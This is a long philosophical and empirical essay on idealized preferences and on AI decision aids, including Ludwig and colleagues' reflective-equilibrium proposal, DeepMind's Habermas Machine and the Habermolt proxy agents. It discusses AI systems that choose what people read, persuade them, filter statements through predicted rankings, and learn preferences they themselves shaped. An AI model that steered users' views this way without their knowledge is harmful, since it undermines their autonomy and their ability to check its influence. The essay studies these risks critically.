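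In his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch challenged the whole project. As Sobel presents the argument, Enoch compares idealizing someone's desires to improving a watch. We replace a weak battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch shows it more reliably. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Likewise, if some things were good for Ana whatever she wanted, informing her desires might help her find them. But these theories hold that her desires are what make things good for her, so Enoch asks why they don't use the desires she already has. He suspects that their defenders idealize because actual desires give implausible answers, which would mean they rely on some other standard.

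By 2009 Sobel was defending idealization against this charge. He replies that there is an independent fact to get right, which is what each option would be like. He describes a careful taste test for ice cream. The testers clean people's palates between flavors, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that lingering toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavor comes first. They can do all this without any opinion about which flavor should win. And if Ana wants to give because she imagines grateful letters that will never come, then in a sense she doesn't want the pledge as it really is. Enoch held to his objection in a reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

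Sobel's answer gives a good reason to correct Ana's picture of giving. He accepts that an idealization loses this support to the extent that it can't accurately forecast what the options would be like. His own example of the first kisses suggests that no adviser could forecast this for every possible life. His defence therefore supports a better-informed Ana more clearly than an all-knowing one.

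A machine can be wrong about the adviser's opinion, just as someone can be wrong about the time in Enoch's example, so there is reason to improve its prediction. That doesn't help choose which adviser to predict. Sobel's reasoning suggests judging materials by whether they make Ana's idea of the options more accurate. By that test she should read both the budgeting guides, which show what she would give up, and the accounts of lives saved, which show what the money can do, although she can't clear away the effects of one list before starting the other.

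### Advisers who disagree

Carlsmith's essay looks for something that could pick out the right way to idealize a person, and complete information is the most natural candidate. But a being with complete information might have a mind the size of a galaxy and recommend things in terms the original person couldn't follow. It would also still have to settle conflicts between values. If Ana is torn between strangers in need and her own family, more facts may show her what is at stake for each, but not how much weight each deserves.

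Ana's present attitudes could determine the procedure instead, but she may be as divided about how to decide as she is about giving. It would also be odd to treat her opinions about procedure as beyond question. If a method she approved of led her to give up something she cherished, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

Using her idealized attitudes to choose the procedure is circular, and many procedures would lead her to approve of them. Carlsmith notes that someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could look back on the brainwashing as enlightenment. The people who read only one of Ana's lists and were glad of it showed a milder form of this.

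One of his examples is a hypothetical novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, yet regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her has a perfectly accurate forecast, but she still doesn't know whether the novel would enlighten or corrupt her, or whether her adviser ought to have read it.

Carlsmith concludes that nothing further settles which idealized self has authority. People can treat many imagined selves as advisers and trust some more than others, but they have to choose whom to trust, and that choice partly creates their values. If he is right, Ana would still have to choose even if a machine predicted every possible version of her adviser without error, and a machine that reported only one version would be making that choice for her.

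### One endpoint, several or none

How much this matters in practice depends on how far the advisers disagree. Suppose that before Ana reads either of her two lists, she is equally likely to endorse giving or not (odds of 1 to 1). Reading only the budgeting guides would bring her probability of endorsing it to 0.3 (odds of 3 to 7). Reading only the accounts of lives saved would bring it to 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1). This time her adviser reads both.

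If each list always multiplies her odds by the same factor, then

final odds = 1 × 3/7 × 9 = 27/7

and her probability is 27/34, or about 0.79. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so neither does the order of reading. But the first list might instead change how she takes the second. After the accounts she could read the guides as advice on how to afford the pledge, and after the guides she could read the accounts as appeals she has already budgeted for. If the second list then has no effect, she stays wherever the first one left her. Or she might always be swayed by whatever she read last.

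| How the lists affect Ana | Guides, then accounts | Accounts, then guides | If she goes on rereading both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has the same force in any order | 0.79 | 0.79 | stays at 0.79 |
| The first shapes how she reads the second | 0.30 | 0.90 | stays where it was |
| The latest one decides | 0.90 | 0.30 | alternates between 0.30 and 0.90 |

When the order of the two lists makes no difference, the system can report a single figure of 0.79 and say it applies to someone who has read both. The remaining uncertainty is about Ana herself. The figure would be a neutral endpoint if it also stayed the same under every other set of materials and every announced forecast. Even then, hearing it could change what the real Ana decides this month, because she hasn't finished reading.

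An experiment could miss the effect of reading order. Suppose 794 of a thousand people would endorse giving if they read the guides first, and 794 would if they read the accounts first. Some might endorse it only in the first case, and an equal number only in the second. The totals would then match even though the order decided the answer for all of these people, and Ana could be one of them. Nobody can test her both ways, because she can read each list for the first time only once.

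When Ana's conclusion depends on which list she reads first, an honest forecast has to include the order, as in "0.9 if you start with the accounts, 0.3 if you start with the guides". The system could report the average, 0.6, which would be right if a coin toss chose the order. But it would give the same forecast if Ana would reach 0.6 either way, and she has reason to care about the order only if it changes her conclusion. A system that also chose the order could forecast either 0.9 or 0.3 and be right, just as it could when it chose the list.

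crazy88 and the co-author consider a way to combine such answers, based on Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. A machine would simulate many versions of a person, developed along different paths, and let them vote and trade. They present this as a way to estimate what someone values, which can tolerate some error, and not as a definition of it. They also warn that the result might depend on who gets a seat. In Ana's case it would. If half the simulated Anas read each list first, 60 percent of them vote for giving. If three quarters read the guides first, only 45 percent do, and the motion fails.

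It might be more accurate to leave the disagreement unresolved. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, a forum outline of Sobel's 1994 paper, suggests that when some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable. A theory of someone's good may not need to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness shouldn't classify every head as either bald or not bald. Ana could then be told that informed versions of her disagree and that neither side is making a mistake.

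When the latest list Ana read decides her view, she has no final view to forecast. The system can still predict what she would endorse on a given date after a given reading schedule, and report that her view shows no sign of settling. If she spends equal time at each figure, her average is again 0.6, but this describes how often she changes her mind. Whoever chooses the last day of reading now chooses the answer, so a forecast of her "considered view" would be misleading without the schedule.

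Real reflection could fail to settle in less regular ways. Sobel objected in 1994 that people's outlooks change over time, so each person has a series of informed selves who may give conflicting advice. Picking the self from one particular day seems arbitrary unless the person has a reason to prefer it.

### Do reasonable routes agree?

These disagreements may be rare. Once we exclude brainwashing, drugs and obvious errors, most ways of becoming better informed might lead a person to much the same conclusions. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. He also points out that partial agreement can be enough for many purposes, since hardly any of his idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. Ana's informed selves might disagree about whether she should give away a tenth of her income, but still agree that she shouldn't borrow money to do it or support a wasteful charity.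 The system could report those points of agreement with confidence and say that the rest depends on how she becomes better informed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky included a similar condition in "coherent extrapolated volition", his 2004 proposal for what a very capable AI should aim at. The AI would rely on what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster, where those wishes converge.

Evidence of convergence would need careful interpretation, though. If one model simulates a thousand versions of Ana, they may agree because the model tends to continue arguments in the same way. Agreement among a thousand real people who had read different things would be better evidence, although it might not apply to Ana. The system could also produce agreement by dismissing lines of reasoning as unreasonable whenever they reached unusual conclusions. To prevent this, someone would have to decide which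 lines of reasoning count before seeing their conclusions.

Even if every reasonable route of reflection led to the same conclusion, Ana might not have to accept it. Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self, however many routes led to it. This seems right for someone with firm convictions, who would be risking something they already value. Ana began the month undecided, so she has less to lose by following the shared conclusion.

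### Rules chosen beforehand

If the routes disagree, Ana can still choose one herself. Before she turns the system on, she could decide to read both lists, toss a coin for the order, talk to her sister each week, hear no forecasts, and give her answer on the last day of the month. That would give the question of what she would conclude a definite meaning. If the first list shapes how she reads the second, the correct forecast is 0.6 before the toss and either 0.3 or 0.9 after it. Tossing a coin is no wiser a way to choose the order than letting the system choose, but it prevents the order from being chosen to improve the system's score.

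Similarly, Sobel's taste testers settle the procedure without knowing which flavor will win. His reasoning also limits the rules somewhat. If a rule kept Ana from learning what the pledge would cost, she would be choosing something other than the real pledge.

Carlsmith's doubts about present attitudes still apply. People can sincerely endorse procedures that keep them ignorant, and Ana may have no settled view about how long to think or whom to consult. If she asks the system to help her write the rules, it can influence her at that stage. She could avoid this by writing them with her sister, but then her sister could influence her.

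She also has to decide when she may change the rules. They hardly restrain her if she can change them whenever she dislikes where they are leading, but if she can never change them, an early mistake will go uncorrected. As a compromise, she could allow only changes she would have wanted whichever way her view was moving, such as starting again after finding false figures in one of the lists. This would rule out changes made only because she disliked the likely answer. But on Carlsmith's view, that dislike might reveal a value of hers that the procedure has missed, and she would have to judge for herself whether it did.

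## A decision aid meant to bring people to their considered choice

Few people would set rules for their own reflection before choosing a pension or a credit card, but many of them choose badly. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems should guide each person to the choice they would make if they thought carefully about all the information available at the time. They call this choice the person's reflective equilibrium, borrowing a term the philosopher John Rawls used for moral judgments. The proposal is the strongest argument for having one system both predict a person's considered choice and supply the information they consider, because it starts from a problem that simpler policies can't solve.

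### Mistakes that differ from person to person

When one American employer enrolled workers in its pension plan automatically and let them opt out, initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent, according to Thaler and Sunstein's *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003). Ludwig and colleagues ask whether changes like this make people better off. Someone who saves more has to spend less or borrow more. The extra saving may be worth it if they give up restaurant meals but not if they give up visits to ageing parents, and even complete spending records wouldn't show how much those visits meant to them.

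Let X stand for a person's preferences and circumstances, D(X) for the choice they actually make, and D*(X) for their considered choice. The error is

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

Suppose three colleagues each save 3 percent of their pay, and the third is about to be evicted.

| Colleague | Saves now, D(X) | Would save after careful thought, D*(X) | Error, ε(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 0 |
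| Third | 3 | 0 | +3 |

Someone who thinks that choices reveal what people want assumes that people make no errors, and leaves all three colleagues alone. A designer who nudges assumes that people err in the same direction, at least on average. A default savings rate of 8 percent would help the first colleague and harm the third, unless she opted out. A traditional recommender system suggests what similar people chose, on the assumption that their errors cancel out, so it would suggest 3 percent to everyone. Ludwig et al. want an aid that can tell the first colleague to save more and the third to save less.

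Predicting people's behaviour more accurately won't produce an aid that brings them to their considered choice. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns to predict a radiologist's diagnoses, when the goal is the radiologist's reflective judgment. The algorithm can learn the mistakes the radiologist makes when tired, along with the radiologist's expertise.

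The target, D*(X), is less demanding than the fully informed adviser that philosophers imagined. It depends only on information the person could feasibly have had, so it largely avoids Rosati's objection. Later events and changes of taste don't make it mistaken.

### The pension scheme

The model case is a savings scheme that Thaler and Benartzi (2004) described in *Save More Tomorrow*. A manufacturing company first tried it in 1998. According to Chicago Booth's *Save More Tomorrow*, 286 of 315 eligible employees agreed to meet an investment consultant, and 79 of them took his advice to save more immediately. He offered the other 207 a plan to raise their saving by three percentage points at each pay rise, and 162 of them (78 percent) joined. Members could leave at any time, but 98 percent stayed through two pay rises and 80 percent through three. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to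 11.6 percent of pay in 28 months.

Ludwig and colleagues value the conversation as well as the result. The consultant's software usually recommended the maximum the plan allowed, but the consultant first asked people what they could manage. They then chose different amounts and starting dates, and those who joined the plan set their own future defaults. An algorithm could have this conversation with everyone, answer questions at any hour, and forecast risks such as job loss better than a human adviser could.

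The consultant also acted on a prediction. He expected the average worker to do nothing after seeing the software's full recommendation, so he capped the advised increase in saving at five percentage points unless people said they would raise it by more. This was probably kind, but it meant that workers considered a figure he had picked based on how he expected them to react.

Staying in the plan doesn't show that people endorsed it on reflection either, because the plan uses inertia to keep members in, as Benartzi and Thaler (2013) explain in *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis*. The take-up figures also don't show what the savers gave up, a question Ludwig and colleagues ask about automatic enrolment.

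### What the aid would do

Ludwig and colleagues expect algorithms to narrow down people's options before they choose and to carry out the choice afterwards, for instance by filling in forms. Algorithms could also help people choose, partly by explaining things more clearly. In New York City, 47 percent of people with a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear in court, and a clearer form cut that rate by seven percentage points. A language model can rewrite such a form in seconds, and can also rewrite a credit card offer each time the company finds a new way to obscure the fees.

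An aid could also point out errors in reasoning. In one experiment, 85 percent of students said they would spend the last tenth of a $10 million budget to finish developing a plane, although a rival had already built a better and cheaper one. Most students declined when the researchers didn't mention the money already spent.

That case has a right answer, or something close to one, because the earlier money is gone either way, but Ana's question about giving a tenth of her income has no such answer. An aid could warn her that a vivid story about one child can outweigh statistics about thousands, or that people tend to stick with what they already do. Both warnings are fair, but the first discourages giving and the second encourages it. Nagaraj (2025) broadly supports the proposal but raises this problem in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, noting that design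 choices can tilt reflection towards whatever the system treats as salient.

### Letting the algorithm do the reflecting

Ludwig and colleagues define their goal by the choice people reach, however they reach it. They write that a person need not reflect at all, provided the choice is close to the one reflection would have produced. Designers then decide how much of the thinking to hand over to the aid, weighing the effort saved against the benefits of agency.

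This is plainly sensible for some kinds of thinking. Thaler has said that even an economist would struggle with most of the calculations behind a lifetime savings plan, and Ana loses nothing if a machine works out what the pledge would cost her after tax. It is less clearly sensible for weighing her family's comfort against strangers' health. If she hasn't decided how much each matters, there may be no considered choice to predict until she has thought about it. If her answer depends on which list she reads first, D*(X) has no single value even when she has all the information, so a system that reflects on her behalf has to pick an order.

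Delegation also removes a check on the forecast. If Ana thinks for a month, her answer can prove the system wrong. But if she adopts whatever choice it predicts, either prediction, "you would give" or "you would refuse", will come true once she hears it.

The pension case gives a reason to keep people involved. Ludwig and colleagues point out that a worker who doesn't know she was automatically enrolled may go on spending as before and end up in debt, so a saving rate that is right for someone who understands it can be wrong for her. Nagaraj adds that people value outcomes more, and regret them less, when they feel the decision was theirs.

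Other researchers have designed aids that leave more of the thinking to the user. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and Hung (2025) object in *Reflection Before Action* that language models often steer people towards solutions. They developed a way to show people the patterns in their own thinking before they decide. Their participants believed their unassisted reflections were deeper and broader than the measurements indicated, which suggests that people reflecting alone may stop too early. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an AI that asks questions and, when someone wants information, prompts them to look it up themselves. After it asked how work requirements for Medicaid would operate in practice, one participant realised that their support for them rested on abstract arguments. Such a system has less control over what people read, but its questions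 still direct their attention.

### No neutral way to present a choice

Thaler and Sunstein argue that a designer can't present options without influencing what people choose. A cafeteria director who learns that the order of the food affects what people eat still has to put it in some order. An employer has to decide whether workers who never return the retirement plan form are enrolled. Requiring everyone to answer also affects enrolment, which is higher than under an opt-in rule and lower than under an opt-out rule. If people's choices depend on the rule, asking them what they would choose can't settle which rule to use.

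Ludwig and colleagues accept this, and conclude that designers need a way to tell which presentation is right. Their position is coherent because a neutral endpoint doesn't require a neutral presentation. If Ana would eventually refuse whichever list she read and whatever forecast she heard, the presentations might still affect her along the way, but they wouldn't determine the result. Thaler and Sunstein also acknowledge that most people will sometimes make the same choice regardless of the starting point. An experimenter can look for such cases by varying the presentation and seeing whose choices stay the same.

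### Testing a choice with further information

Nobody observes a real person's considered choice, D*(X). Nagaraj tested the proposal on simulated car buyers and found that prompting a biased buyer to reflect on its own values corrected the bias, while a general nudge did not. But he had built the buyer with a bias against its considered choice, so he knew that choice in advance.

For real people, Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a small random sample of an aid's users different information, suggestions and framings. Users who have reached their considered choice should be less likely to change it. The researchers call this method imperfect and would rely on it only in some circumstances.

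Economists use a similar idea. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) imagine a company that asks customers for permission to use their data. 40 percent give permission if they have to opt in, and 65 percent do if they have to opt out. If the default never pushes anyone away from the option it favors, 40 percent would give permission under either rule, 35 percent would refuse under either, and 25 percent follow the default. Of the 75 percent who choose consistently, 53 percent prefer to give permission. Goldin and Reck warn that this reasoning fails if people make the same mistake however the choice is presented.

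Their method also needs nearly random assignment of customers to the two rules. In the test for decision aids, everyone in the sample has already used the aid, so its influence is present under every later presentation.

Suppose a company has two versions of an aid for people like Ana. The first gives them the budgeting guides, then warns them that charities raise money with moving stories, and 300 of 1,000 users endorse giving. The second gives them the accounts of lives saved, then warns them that people who dwell on their budgets always find a reason to wait, and 900 of 1,000 users endorse giving. The company then shows 100 users of each version the other version's list, and five in each group change their minds.

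Both versions pass the test, since people stuck with 95 percent of their choices. Yet at least 600 of every thousand people would choose differently depending on which version they used. If each person has a single considered choice, at least one version is wrong for each of those 600, so one of the versions must be wrong for at least 300 people in every thousand. The test would have led the company to expect about 50. If the company then kept the version with the higher pass rate, it would be selecting for aids that make people less likely to change their minds.

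The warnings in this example work by inoculation, as the psychologist William McGuire called it in 1961. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that meeting a weakened counterargument alerts people that their view is open to attack and leads them to prepare replies. A later meta-analysis found that the resulting resistance to persuasion extends to arguments the treatment didn't mention. An honest aid could have this effect just by summarising the other side. Considering objections is also part of thinking carefully, so Ana's firmness doesn't show whether she weighed the other case or only practised dismissing it.

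Asking her for reasons might not show it either. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) describe secretly changing people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, then asking them to explain the changed answers. People detected no more than 22 percent of the changes. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports that similar changes in Argentina didn't affect voting intentions, and that people were less confident in the altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. Asking how confident she is could therefore reveal some influence that asking for reasons would not.

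The result also depends on when the test happens. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of a chatbot's immediate effect on opinions remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 at follow-up. A same-day test could therefore measure Ana's choice when the aid's influence is strongest. Nagaraj thinks even a choice that passes the test may change after decades of experience. Ludwig and colleagues exclude such later changes by definition, which is easier to accept for a court summons than for a pledge Ana means to keep for life.

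### Independent sources

The company in the example chose both the original materials and the challenge, so it could prepare users for what they would see. The test would be stronger if an outside group supplied the further information without showing it to the company first. The group might ask debt advisers and charity workers for their best arguments, much as organizers prepare balanced briefings for a deliberative poll. If 40 of the 100 users changed their minds, the company's own test would have missed how easily their choices could change. If only five did, that would be better evidence of stable choices than the company's own test, because the aid couldn't have prepared users for those particular arguments.

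Consulting several chatbots adds less independence than it seems to. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n sources have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent sources:

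n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

Three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1 independent people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. The more accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may not be more independent. This evidence covers errors of fact and forecasting in older models, but a shared leaning on questions about charity would be harder to detect because those questions have no answer key.

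The sources can each be biased if their biases differ in the right way. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who consults AI systems from rival drug companies. Each system wants good treatment but also favours its own company's drug. If every prescription benefits exactly one company, the biases cancel when averaged. Collina and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, competition between such advisers can serve the doctor as well as a perfectly aligned adviser would. The biases no longer cancel if the best treatment is no drug at all, because every company is biased against that option. Ana would similarly need some sources with no interest in her giving to any charity. The theorems also take the user's goals as fixed, so they apply better to what she needs to know about charities than to how much she should care.

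Independent information can still come too late if the aid has already taught people to resist it. To detect this, the company would have to randomly assign some people to use another aid, or see the outside group's material, before using its own aid. In the example, this would reveal the gap between 300 and 900. The company would then know that at least one version was leading many people away from their considered choice, or that many of them had no single considered choice, but it couldn't tell which from the gap alone.

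## The Habermas Machine, which predicts agreement and drafts what people discuss

A decision aid helps one person at a time. When several people think a question through together, each also reflects on what the others believe, and someone has to put those beliefs into words. Google DeepMind built an AI system that does this. It collects everyone's opinions, drafts statements the group might agree on, and predicts how each person would rank the drafts to choose which ones people see. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, as they summarise him, proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

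### From five opinions to one statement

In the main experiments, groups of about five people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another. Each dealt only with the machine, much as the two sides in a dispute may meet a mediator separately. One question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
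2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, much smaller model, called the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, given the opinion that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats the drafting and the simulated vote until it has several statements to show the group.
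5. People rank the statements they receive, and the same voting rule picks a winner from these real rankings.
6. Each person writes a criticism of the winning statement. The machine then drafts and selects revised statements, using the criticisms as well as the original opinions.
7. People rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, known as the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one head to head wins, and near-identical drafts don't split the vote. Suppose Ana and four other people discuss how much to give to charity, and the reward model predicts these rankings for three of the drafts:

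| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Give a tenth | Give what you can | Giving is a private matter |
| Two others | Giving is a private matter | Give what you can | Give a tenth |
| Ana | Give what you can | Give a tenth | Giving is a private matter |

"Give what you can" beats each of the other two by three to two, although only Ana puts it first. But if the model wrongly predicts that Ana ranks "Give a tenth" first and "Give what you can" second, then "Give a tenth" wins both of its comparisons by three to two, and all five people read that statement instead.

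The predictions therefore filter which statements people see. People's own rankings determine which statement they criticise, but they can rank only statements that won a simulated vote, and the machine has discarded 15 other drafts for each of these. Ana could ask for "Give what you can" in her criticism, and the revision might restore it, but someone with no firm view would have no reason to ask.

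People knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but they didn't see its predictions. The machine influences them only through the statements it gives them to discuss, like a system that picks Ana's reading list without showing her its forecast. It also predicts something more modest than what Ana would want on reflection, namely how she will react to a statement now. That prediction helps select what she reflects on next.

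This filter accounts for much of the machine's success. DeepMind's earlier version (*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, 2022) clearly outperformed a similar model without the final ranking step. *Habermas Machine*, a LessWrong post, notes that in the 2024 study's supplement, the small reward model DeepMind had trained to predict people's rankings did so significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger general-purpose model.

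### The 2024 study

The experiments ran between January and August 2023 and involved 5,734 people. Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each group as the mediator. Mediators were trained to write group statements and received a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after adjusting for the fact that those statements were longer. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in how fairly they summed up the group's opinions. This comparison left out the criticism stage, so it is evidence only that the machine wrote somewhat better first drafts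 than briefly trained amateurs.

Participants' criticisms improved the statements. In the main experiments, 1,692 people chose between the original and revised statements, and they preferred the revision 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have favoured it only because it came last, so another 50 groups ranked revisions from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received their criticisms. The groups preferred the revisions that used their criticisms.

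People also changed their positions. Before and after the session, they rated how far they agreed with a claim such as "Taxes are too high". The study measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of the group on each side. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority can turn a three-to-two split, which scores 20 points, into a four-to-one split, which scores 60, so the average rise is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

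Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement. Their agreement didn't change, so learning what others think was apparently not enough to increase it. A human mediator may do as well as the machine, though. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where people preferred the mediator's statement.

People reported no change in their view after 60 percent of rounds, and a shift toward the group's view after 30 percent. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own written opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. The machine's statements were longer and more polished, so some people may just have found their view better expressed. Others may have adopted part of a new view along with the wording.

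The majority gained support in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, and the minority did in 20 to 26 percent. Minorities made up 29 percent of a group on average, and an analysis of the text gave their opinions a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones, so the machine didn't simply repeat the majority's opinion. The 2022 paper also found that when the system silently left some members' opinions out, those members were more likely to dissent from the result, so people weren't approving statements just because they were fluent.

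The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five questions, opinion in the separate groups tended to move the same way. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent and support for making asylum easier to obtain from 39 to 51 percent, but views on Brexit didn't change.

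Habermas's theory, as Tessler and colleagues describe it, predicts such convergence, but a slant in the machine could also cause it. They checked whether groups that read more statements on the "agree" side of their own median opinion moved further towards agreeing, and found no significant relationship. This is evidence against one kind of bias, but the check compares groups with one another, so it could miss an influence that affected all of them equally, such as an argument the machine always included or always left out. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so we can't tell from the assembly where these people would have ended up without the machine.

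### What the developers had not shown by 2026

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (January 2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues discuss what it would take to use the machine in public decisions. They had tested it only on groups of up to five. Seeking endorsement from hundreds of people might produce short, bland statements, and nobody could easily check whether a summary of a thousand opinions was faithful. They suggest dividing a thousand people into a hundred tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages, which would let people inspect each stage. But a view held by one person in ten could have only one supporter at every table, and each stage would add another round of predicted votes.

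They doubt that any model will ever predict people's preferences perfectly, and warn that errors may affect some people more than others, such as those who don't write in standard English. One remedy they propose is to show people the predictions during the discussion and let them correct mistakes. This would have helped Ana, whose misread ranking changed what everyone saw. But seeing forecasts about themselves could also influence people's views.

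The machine also has no way to ensure that its drafts cover a group's range of opinion, beyond avoiding exact duplicates. It doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement, whereas deliberative polls give people balanced briefing materials first. It also relies on people being sincere, and someone who used it repeatedly might learn to misstate an opinion to pull the group statement their way. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues still considered it an open question whether people would take part in good faith when a real decision was at stake, and whether trust in the machine would survive a political fight.

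### Learning from people it has influenced

The reward model learns from rankings by people who have read the machine's statements. A later version could therefore learn preferences that an earlier version helped create, and treat them as preferences people had all along.

Part of this loop operated while DeepMind was developing the machine. In successive rounds of data collection, people ranked statements from one version, and the researchers used those rankings to train the next. The training data, from 2,473 people, included criticisms as well as opinions, so some rankings apparently came from people who had already read and criticised an earlier statement. The evaluation used separate data from 2,673 people, and the 2024 paper describes no retraining during it, so the machine was not adapting to the people it was being tested on.

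A smaller loop runs within each discussion and needs no retraining. Ana reads the first statement and writes a criticism of it, which helps the reward model predict how she will rank the revisions. In the larger loop, a machine in regular use would gradually change a population's views and then learn from them. This loop is only a possibility, and neither the 2024 paper nor the 2026 assessment reports a test for it.

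If it did happen, the voting rule could make it stronger. Suppose a town of 1,000 people uses the machine every month and retrains it on their rankings. The reward model predicts that 510 of them prefer "Give what you can" to "Give a tenth". That narrow lead is enough for the first statement to win every simulated vote between the two, so residents keep reading it and never see the second. If familiarity makes them like it more, the next rankings will match the prediction. The model would also receive no new rankings of "Give a tenth", so it couldn't detect a shift in opinion towards that statement. The operators could reduce this risk by showing each group one draft picked at random, though some of the drafts shown would be less popular.

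### Whether deliberation should aim at agreement

The machine searches for the statement that people will endorse most, and several critics object that this assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but argues that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and people's autonomy.

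In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the developers misread Habermas. According to the paper, Habermas thinks people should enter a discussion open to agreeing, but he doesn't require it to end in agreement, and he has called consensus "unattainable". The machine always ends with a statement and can't report that two positions are irreconcilable. People also write and vote in private, so nobody has to defend a reason to someone who rejects it.

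Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine treats preferences as formed outside deliberation, so its only task is to satisfy them. This describes the design fairly, since the reward model just predicts rankings. But people's positions did move, which makes the objection more serious. Like the recommender system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the machine can change preferences that its objective takes as given. That objective doesn't distinguish changes caused by a good argument from changes caused by an appealing phrase.

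Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated the complaint about agreement. In 2024 they wrote that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse one because they think it reflects a fair process and includes their remaining disagreements. In their 2026 paper, they add that "common ground" means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A statement could report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Tessler and colleagues also want people to treat the machine's statements as proposals they are free to reject.

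These replies show only that the machine can report a disagreement. It will show the group a frank account of a deep split only if the reward model predicts that people would rank that account above a vaguer statement that everyone could accept. Treating the statements as proposals is a better safeguard, although people can reject only the statements they are shown.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a group's collective will doesn't exist independently of the procedure that represents it, though some representations are more reasonable than others. If they are right, a group has no neutral endpoint, and two fair procedures could lead the same five people to different statements. They would use systems like the Habermas Machine to help people explore one another's views, and they warn against letting the systems make binding decisions.

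*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes ways for people to contest a statement. The system would link each clause to the opinions behind it, and regenerate the clause without a given opinion to see how much that opinion mattered. People could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and each statement would have to list the conflicts it left unresolved. Nobody has yet tested this design. It would help people dispute a statement's wording, but they would also need to see some of the rejected drafts to judge what the predictions had filtered out.

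### Habermolt and its absent users

People who use the Habermas Machine still write, read and vote for themselves. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, May 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents can do all of this for their users. An agent interviews its user and records what it learns in a text file called its memory. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough. It then writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winning statement from the rankings. Users needn't know that a discussion is taking place, though they can edit or withdraw their agent's contributions later.

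Here the predicted view replaces the person's own reflection. If Ana's agent joins a discussion about giving and she never considers the question herself, the predicted view counts as her opinion and nothing contradicts it.

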